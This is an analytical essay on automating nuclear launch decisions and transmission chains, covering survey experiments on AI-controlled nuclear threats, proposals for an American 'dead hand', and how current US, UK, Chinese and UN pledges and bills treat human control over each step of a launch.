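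The story is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin says he will fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

In the first survey, one group of respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Another group read that he had announced a completely automated response, in which Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the second group also read that the system was switched on. A third group read a vaguer nuclear threat, which was less credible and less effective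 than the other two.

The second survey left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The third survey, of Members of Parliament, used the same milder wording. Because there were so few MPs, each read both the automated and the human threat, in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from those to the human one.

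| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39 percent for both) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but chance could explain the gap | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

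In the first survey, 20 percent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the human one. Under either threat, 42 to 47 percent still supported crossing it. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that perceived danger rose by over 13 points among more than 1,000 members of the public, a figure that presumably comes from the second survey.

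Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that automation would work against the country making the threat by frightening people into supporting more military spending and opposing nuclear disarmament. The first survey found no significant effect on either. One reason may be that any nuclear threat from Russia had already pushed people most of the way toward these views, leaving little room for further change.

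In theory, automation makes a threat more believable, and people back down because they believe it. Only the first survey found both effects. In the second, people believed the automated threat more but were not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test either.

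The result for MPs is the most relevant to policy but the most fragile, because nine points is about ten of the 117 MPs. Each MP also saw both versions, so they could work out what the researchers were comparing, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite other research that found this design reliable.

Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that the wording changed the public's answers. The surveys are a much weaker guide to what a government would do with allies to consult and real cities at risk. Respondents were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system, which skipped the hardest part of the strategy, convincing an adversary that the system exists. The automated version mentioned AI and included a second public announcement by Putin, so the surveys cannot show whether a simple rule-based trigger would have had the same effect.

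They also tested something well beyond automated transmission, since the imaginary Russian computer detects an attack and decides to fire. Nobody asked whether people would be more frightened if a human made the decision and machines carried it out without fail.

Even if the nine-point effect is real, automation might still leave Russia worse off. Suppose that NATO would intervene 50 percent of the time against a human threat and 41 percent of the time against an automated one, and that if it did, Putin would fire 5 percent of the time and the machine 95 percent. The chance of a nuclear launch would rise from 2.5 percent to about 39 percent. These figures are invented, and a nine-point change in MPs' support need not mean a nine-point change in what NATO does. But with an effect of this size, NATO would still intervene in many cases. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but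 modest" and argue that NATO countries should not build such systems.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In the best-known case for automating an American response, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued on defensive grounds that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time, a problem they called "attack-time compression". Ballistic missiles take 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might take six.

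They considered four ways the United States could deal with having too little time to respond to an attack. It could build forces able to survive a surprise attack and retaliate, for example by moving missiles by road and rail. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could place its own weapons near its rivals' borders, so that they would face the same shortage of time and become willing to negotiate. Or it could build an AI system that detected an attack, chose a response from those the president had approved beforehand, and directed the forces to carry it out.

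The fourth option would at least fit the time available. In Blair's timeline, the Minuteman missiles need five minutes to leave their silos. With 15 minutes of warning, a machine would therefore have ten minutes to detect the attack, choose a response and send the order, and with six minutes of warning it would have one. Automating transmission alone would not save enough time, because the briefing and the president's decision take too long. The proposal avoids that delay by moving the decision to a date before the attack.

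The proposed American system would lack one of Perimeter's main protections. The Soviet system needed nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before it could act. *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019) points out that the American one would not necessarily wait for a detonation, so a convincing false alarm might be enough to start a war.

Critics first questioned whether the threat was new. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, noted that Russia's Avangard, a warhead that glides to its target, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary missile and so gives more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but have been for decades.

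The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) takes the opposite view of gliding weapons, saying that they get much closer before anyone detects them and cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. The two accounts may describe different sensors. Satellites should see the rocket that launches the glider, as they would any large missile, but the glider flies lower and so comes into view of ground radar later. The president might therefore get the first warning on time but the confirmation late. Improving the sensors would be a better response to that delay than letting a machine act on the first warning, which the delay does little to justify.

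O'Brien also doubted that a machine would have an accurate picture of events. Computers have mastered the game of Go, but a Go board shows where every stone is. Before a nuclear war, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting started it would attack the sensors and their links. AI has improved enormously since 2019, but a better program cannot get data from a destroyed sensor. Michael Horowitz, one of the two researchers behind the British surveys, told Field that designers would have to train a warning program entirely on simulated attacks.

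Horowitz mainly objected that the United States does not need the system. If its submarines can retaliate whatever happens, it can tolerate having less time. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike means a first has already happened. This is true, but firing sooner would not necessarily save the people targeted by the first strike, because the attacker's missiles would already be in the air. O'Brien listed cheaper ways to keep retaliation possible, including more mobile command posts, British-style letters of last resort, and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight.

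In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He said that AI was only one of four options in the article they criticized, and that the article's title was meant to draw readers to a neglected subject. He also objected that people expect perfection from machines but not from humans. He argued that the United States had avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of protection rather than flawless individuals, and that it could surround AI with layers too.

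Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) set out a firmer and more detailed version of the proposal. In peacetime, a new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response by itself. During a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy so, which is almost exactly the steering-wheel tactic.

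Several programs of different design would have to agree before information moved forward, and a person would step in if they did not. This is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but it leaves the hardest cases to someone who, by the proposal's own reasoning, may have no time or may already be dead. The programs could also fail together if they relied on the same faulty sensor.

Lowther and McGiffin say that their system avoids giving AI the authority to decide, and the president would have chosen every response in advance. But in automatic mode, the machine would still have to judge whether an attack is real and which scenario it most resembles. If an attack fell between two scenarios, the machine might trigger a response that the president would never have ordered.

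The peacetime sessions are the best part of the plan. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, and would face the decision without ever having practised it. Rehearsal would help, and it does not require an automatic mode.

They also recall an American precedent for machinery that acts when people cannot. Early B-52 bombers carried a system that would detonate their nuclear bombs if enemy defences had disabled the crew and the aircraft fell below a set height. The system acted only after people had sent the bomber to war, so it carried out a decision they had already made.

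### Which states would automate most?

Perimeter fits the view of Horowitz and colleagues that states unsure of their ability to launch a second strike will take the greatest risks with automation. A state that can retaliate under any circumstances gains little from a faster or more automatic response and still runs the risk of accidents. A state that fears losing its leaders, communications and missiles in a single attack has more to gain. Former American officials made the same distinction on ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, arguing that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

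More recent evidence for this hypothesis is weaker. In 2018 Putin presented the Poseidon torpedo, which steers itself across an ocean, as a response to American missile defences. Horowitz and colleagues also cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and that China is investing in AI partly for this reason. These examples concern weapons and warning, not the automation of launch orders. AI Frontiers mentions a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study might have missed secret projects, but it doesn't support the hypothesis.

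Britain is a harder case for the theory. It has a small force and one capital that an enemy could destroy very quickly, yet it relies on a handwritten letter and a submarine commander. A state that fears losing its leadership has a reason to delegate the leader's role, but it can delegate to a person instead of a machine. The United States also did this during the Cold War, when it gave some commanders authority to retaliate. A state will presumably prefer a machine if it does not trust its officers with that power.

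A second hypothesis, from Horowitz and colleagues, is that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Schwartz and Horowitz add that such a regime would find it easier to convince others that it had automated, because everybody would understand why it preferred a computer to its generals.

The commentary in AI Frontiers predicts the opposite. It argues that political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would never hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian rulers would be the least willing of all. China's "chairman responsibility system", for example, reserves the authority to launch nuclear weapons for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party.

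The two predictions conflict only if automation means automating the decision. A ruler who fears his officers and insists on deciding everything himself has a strong reason to automate the steps below him, because each officer removed is one fewer who could refuse his order or fire without it. But a machine that decided whether to launch would take power from him. The rulers whom AI Frontiers has in mind may therefore be the least likely to build a dead hand and the most likely to want a transmission chain that nobody can stop.

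If only the ruler can start a launch, he becomes a more tempting target, because killing him may disarm the country, at least for a while. Appointing a deputy with the power to retaliate would solve this, but a ruler afraid of a coup may fear the deputy more than the enemy. A dead hand that he could switch on in a crisis, as Soviet leaders could with Perimeter, would preserve the threat of retaliation without creating a rival, though he would still have to trust the engineers who maintained it.

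Other countries can strengthen this temptation. Horowitz and colleagues expect AI to help armed forces search for mobile missiles and submarines, which many states count on to survive a first strike. The Institute for Law & AI imagines much more advanced AI making it easier to assassinate leaders with drones, and more nuclear states building dead hands in response. If the insecure-arsenal hypothesis is right, a country that gets better at finding its rival's weapons or killing its rival's leaders gives that rival a reason to take people out of the chain.

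## What do laws and pledges require?

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but most of these promises concern the decision to use them. So a machine that carried out a president's order without further human help would break few of them.

Three designs show where the texts differ. In the first, computers relay a message from the command centre to the crew, as American computers have done since 1968. In the second, a computer also checks that the order is genuine, and the crew turn their keys when it displays "valid". In the third, the missile fires as soon as it receives a valid message, so the last person to act is the officer who sends it.

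### "Informing and executing"

The strongest pledge is one sentence in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a statement of nuclear policy. Under this pledge, a person will stay "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "executing" extends the pledge beyond the president's decision to the transmission chain.

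A missile that fired automatically on receiving a message would almost certainly break this promise, because firing is an action critical to executing a launch. The promise covers all critical actions, and the officer who sends the message takes part only in the first, so it would probably not be enough for a government lawyer to reply that this officer was in the loop.

Automatic relay is easier to judge than automatic authentication, because the United States was already using automatic relays when it made the promise and evidently saw no conflict. For authentication, a person has to compare the codes if that is a critical action in its own right, but a machine may do it if it is only one part of a larger action that ends when the officers turn their keys. The review does not list the critical actions, and neither did General Cotton when he repeated the promise to the Senate in 2025.

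The pledge also applies equally to starting and ending a nuclear strike. If missiles stood down on receiving a valid cancellation, with no crew involved, that would break the pledge as much as an automatic launch would. Yet a mistaken stand-down would usually do far less harm than a mistaken launch.

Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, in a joint paper with the United States for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command, quotes their promise to maintain "human control and involvement" in the same critical actions. This is slightly looser than the American wording. A machine with a human in the loop has to wait until somebody acts, but a person who watched and could step in might count as "involved". The difference has little practical effect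 in Britain at present, because two operators handle the message at every stage.

All of these are statements of policy, and a later government could reword or drop them without asking its legislature.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress dealt with authentication directly in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), American policy is that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section names three safeguards: the way weapons function; "the validation of communications from command authorities", which is authentication; and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions, which covers the crews.

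The section is weak as law. It is labeled a "sense of Congress" in its title, its main verb is "should", and it sets no penalty, spending limit or reporting requirement. It also supports some uses of AI, including making strategic communications more secure. An AI program that checked orders at least as well as the present method would therefore be consistent with the section.

A larger gap is that Section 1638 applies only to AI. A missile that fired whenever two codes matched would not need AI, because engineers could have written the rules for it in the 1970s. So although the section recognises the principle of positive human action, it does not cover the simplest way of building the third design.

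Descriptions of the section can make it sound narrower than it is. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says that it keeps "final authorization" under human control. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) mentions human action in executing the president's decisions, but links this to the position that Presidents Biden and Xi had taken the month before. Their statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the law also concerns carrying out that decision.

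### Bans on machine decisions

An earlier bill, introduced in 2023 but not passed by Congress, might have prohibited the third design outright. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), an entry in a tracker of science legislation, describes the bill's purpose as denying federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system that is not under "meaningful human control". That wording covers the launch as well as the decision. Common Dreams, a news website, reported that the bill would have turned the 2022 pledge into law.

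The main proposal of 2026 is firmer than Section 1638 because it is a true prohibition, but it covers less of the chain. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid the defence secretary from using autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". The word "autonomy" should cover machines that follow fixed rules. But the bill leaves out execution, so all three designs would apparently comply once the president had decided.

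Another clause in the bill bars autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That clause probably would not apply to a missile that fires on a valid message either. The Pentagon's existing directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This missile would not select its targets, because the president would already have chosen the strike plan. The bill's general oversight rules also exempt autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which might include a relay or a computer that checks codes.

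Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the bill on 8 June 2026. According to the Office of Senator Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), it followed a dispute over AI companies' restrictions on the Pentagon's use of their technology, so nuclear weapons were not the main concern. Days later the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its draft of the next defence authorisation act. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's ban covers any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The AI Guardrails Act, a rival bill described by the Office of Senator Slotkin, also concerns the decision to launch.

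The ban is not yet law. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own draft and the version that the House had passed in July. Its announcement did not mention the nuclear clause. (The Senate draft has a Section 1638 of its own, but Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists its subject as phishing-resistant authentication, which has nothing to do with the earlier provision.)

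### Promises between governments

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement does not mention carrying out that decision, so China could remove every person between its leader and its missiles without breaking it. Doing the same would break the United States' 2022 pledge, which also requires human involvement in carrying out the decision.

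Russia has made no comparable pledge. If it adopted the Biden–Xi wording, it might not have to change Perimeter. In Yarynich's account, a leader switches the system on and officers in a bunker decide whether to fire, so people control the decision. The American wording would be harder for Russia to accept, because Perimeter's rockets can launch missiles without any action by the missiles' crews.

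In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, proposed by Mexico, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the eight countries that voted against it in committee as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

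The resolution has the widest scope of any of these texts. It calls for "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it covers ordinary automation and the whole transmission chain. But control over a system need not mean control over each step, and a state could argue that an officer able to switch the system off was enough. A more specific paragraph addresses the decision to use nuclear weapons. It calls on nuclear states to declare that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, though the Assembly cannot compel them to do so.

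Oddly, Britain, France and the United States voted against a demand so close to their own promises. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* shows that the American delegation's complaint about "a global governance regime" concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, and Britain and France did not oppose it, so both countries seem to have objected to something particular to the nuclear text. They may have disliked its emphasis on disarmament, or other countries making demands about their command systems.

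The resolution also calls for further work in meetings of Non-Proliferation Treaty members. The treaty does not regulate how nuclear states send launch orders, but its members can discuss the matter. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference work on the treaty, reprints the resolution's demands. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

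Separate talks on autonomous weapons will probably not fill the gap. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed in November to develop rules by 2028, after Russian opposition had weakened the text. If those rules define an autonomous weapon by its ability to choose targets, as the Pentagon's directive does, they will not cover a missile that launches on command without choosing its target.

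The table gives the most natural reading of each text. Several of the entries are open to argument.

| Text | Automatic relay to the crew | Automatic authentication | Missile that fires on a valid message |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pledge, 2022 | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
| British and French pledge, 2022 | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed, unless AI weakens the check | Against policy if it uses AI; otherwise not covered |
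| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Allowed with human oversight | Allowed with human oversight | Unclear |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

### Checking a promise about software

Even a clear ban on the third design would be hard to verify. Satellites can count silos, but they can't show whether a missile needs a crew to launch it. A state could keep the crews at their posts and change the software so that the missiles could launch without them.

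The United States and Russia already have one unverifiable promise of this kind, their 1994 agreement not to aim missiles at each other. Crews can load new targets so quickly that an inspection would prove little about where the missiles were aimed a minute later.

Inspectors could in principle read the launch program, then compute a short digital fingerprint of the copy at each site to confirm that it was the same program. But a state would be reluctant to show its rivals the code. It would also own the equipment that computed the fingerprint, and could rig it to give the expected result.

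Random inspections work better against physical changes than against software changes. If a state had rewired 40 of its 400 silos to bypass their crews, inspectors who examined 20 silos chosen at random would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If the state used a software update instead, it could install the update after the inspectors left, and they would find nothing.

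A pledge about hardware would therefore be easier to verify. For example, it could require a switch that a person must close before the launch equipment has any power. Inspectors could trace the wiring, and removing the switches from hundreds of silos would take time. But inspectors would also have to examine every other route to the missile, such as the radio links from American launch aircraft and Perimeter's rockets.

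Congress can check what the American military does more easily than a foreign government can, because it can question officers in secret, demand test results and withhold money. In the 2022 review, the Pentagon promised to commission a study ordered by Congress, an independent assessment of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command systems. Such oversight could make a domestic law enforceable, but it would do little to reassure Russia or China, which would see only what Congress chose to publish.

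### From a principle to working rules

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a November article in the Arms Control Association's journal *Arms Control Today*, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Senate committee's draft contains one fairly detailed set of such safeguards, although they were written for autonomous weapons and military AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

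Some of these rules would suit a launch chain well. A rule requiring the power to stop the system would in effect require a delay, because no one could use that power if the missile fired a second after the message arrived. A log of near misses could include the practice order that Strategic Command once retransmitted as a real one. Records of target selection would be less useful, because the transmission chain does not choose targets.

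The Coons–Reed bill would also require a senior Pentagon official to verify a system before development and again before the armed forces used it. Each verification would be valid for three years. Testers would have to confirm that trained operators could readily understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Much of this work would fall to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

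The exceptions are more worrying for a launch chain. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo saying that human oversight and a manual override would be necessary only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The bill would also let the defence secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. Such exceptions may be sensible for many weapons, but a machine that compares launch codes could pass almost any reliability test, and that would then become the reason for removing people from the launch chain.

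Whether the machine uses AI or fixed rules, a law or pledge covering the transmission chain would need to specify the steps at which a person must act and what happens if that person does nothing. Without the second requirement, a system that launches unless someone stops it within a minute might still count as being under human control.

### The person who only presses a button

Critics can object that a state could follow all these rules and still leave people with nothing to judge. An officer who sees "valid" on a screen and presses "confirm" is in the loop and has taken a positive human action. Neither phrase requires the officer to know why the president gave the order or to be free to refuse it. Automation bias makes the officer more likely to simply press the button.

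Agahi uses an example from conventional war to illustrate the danger of accepting AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. During the 2026 war against Iran, in which the American military used AI to help identify targets, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. The comparison with a launch crew is loose, because choosing a target requires far more interpretation than matching codes. But targeting staff have intelligence they could check, while a missile crew has only the message.

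The Pentagon has long required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but the Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Coons–Reed bill tries to define it by creating two levels of danger. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 is for those that pose a moderate or high risk. The bill does not specify what a person must know or consider at either level.

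The objection is right about judgement, but the button still has some value. If the launch equipment cannot work until a person acts, a software fault or an intruder in the network cannot fire a missile unless it leads that person to press the button. In Torges's terms, the button helps protect the integrity of command by keeping out false orders, but it does not improve the soundness of command.

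The 2022 pledge keeps a human in the loop for executing the president's decisions. It does not require that person to judge the order, since an officer who refuses an order is not executing it. The objection therefore applies to today's missile crews as much as to any future ones. A rule that required judgement would have to give somebody the reasons for the order, time to consider them, and legal protection if they refuse. Officers in the Pentagon command centre have a little of each, and missile crews have almost none. No law or pledge now in force requires the United States to give either group more.
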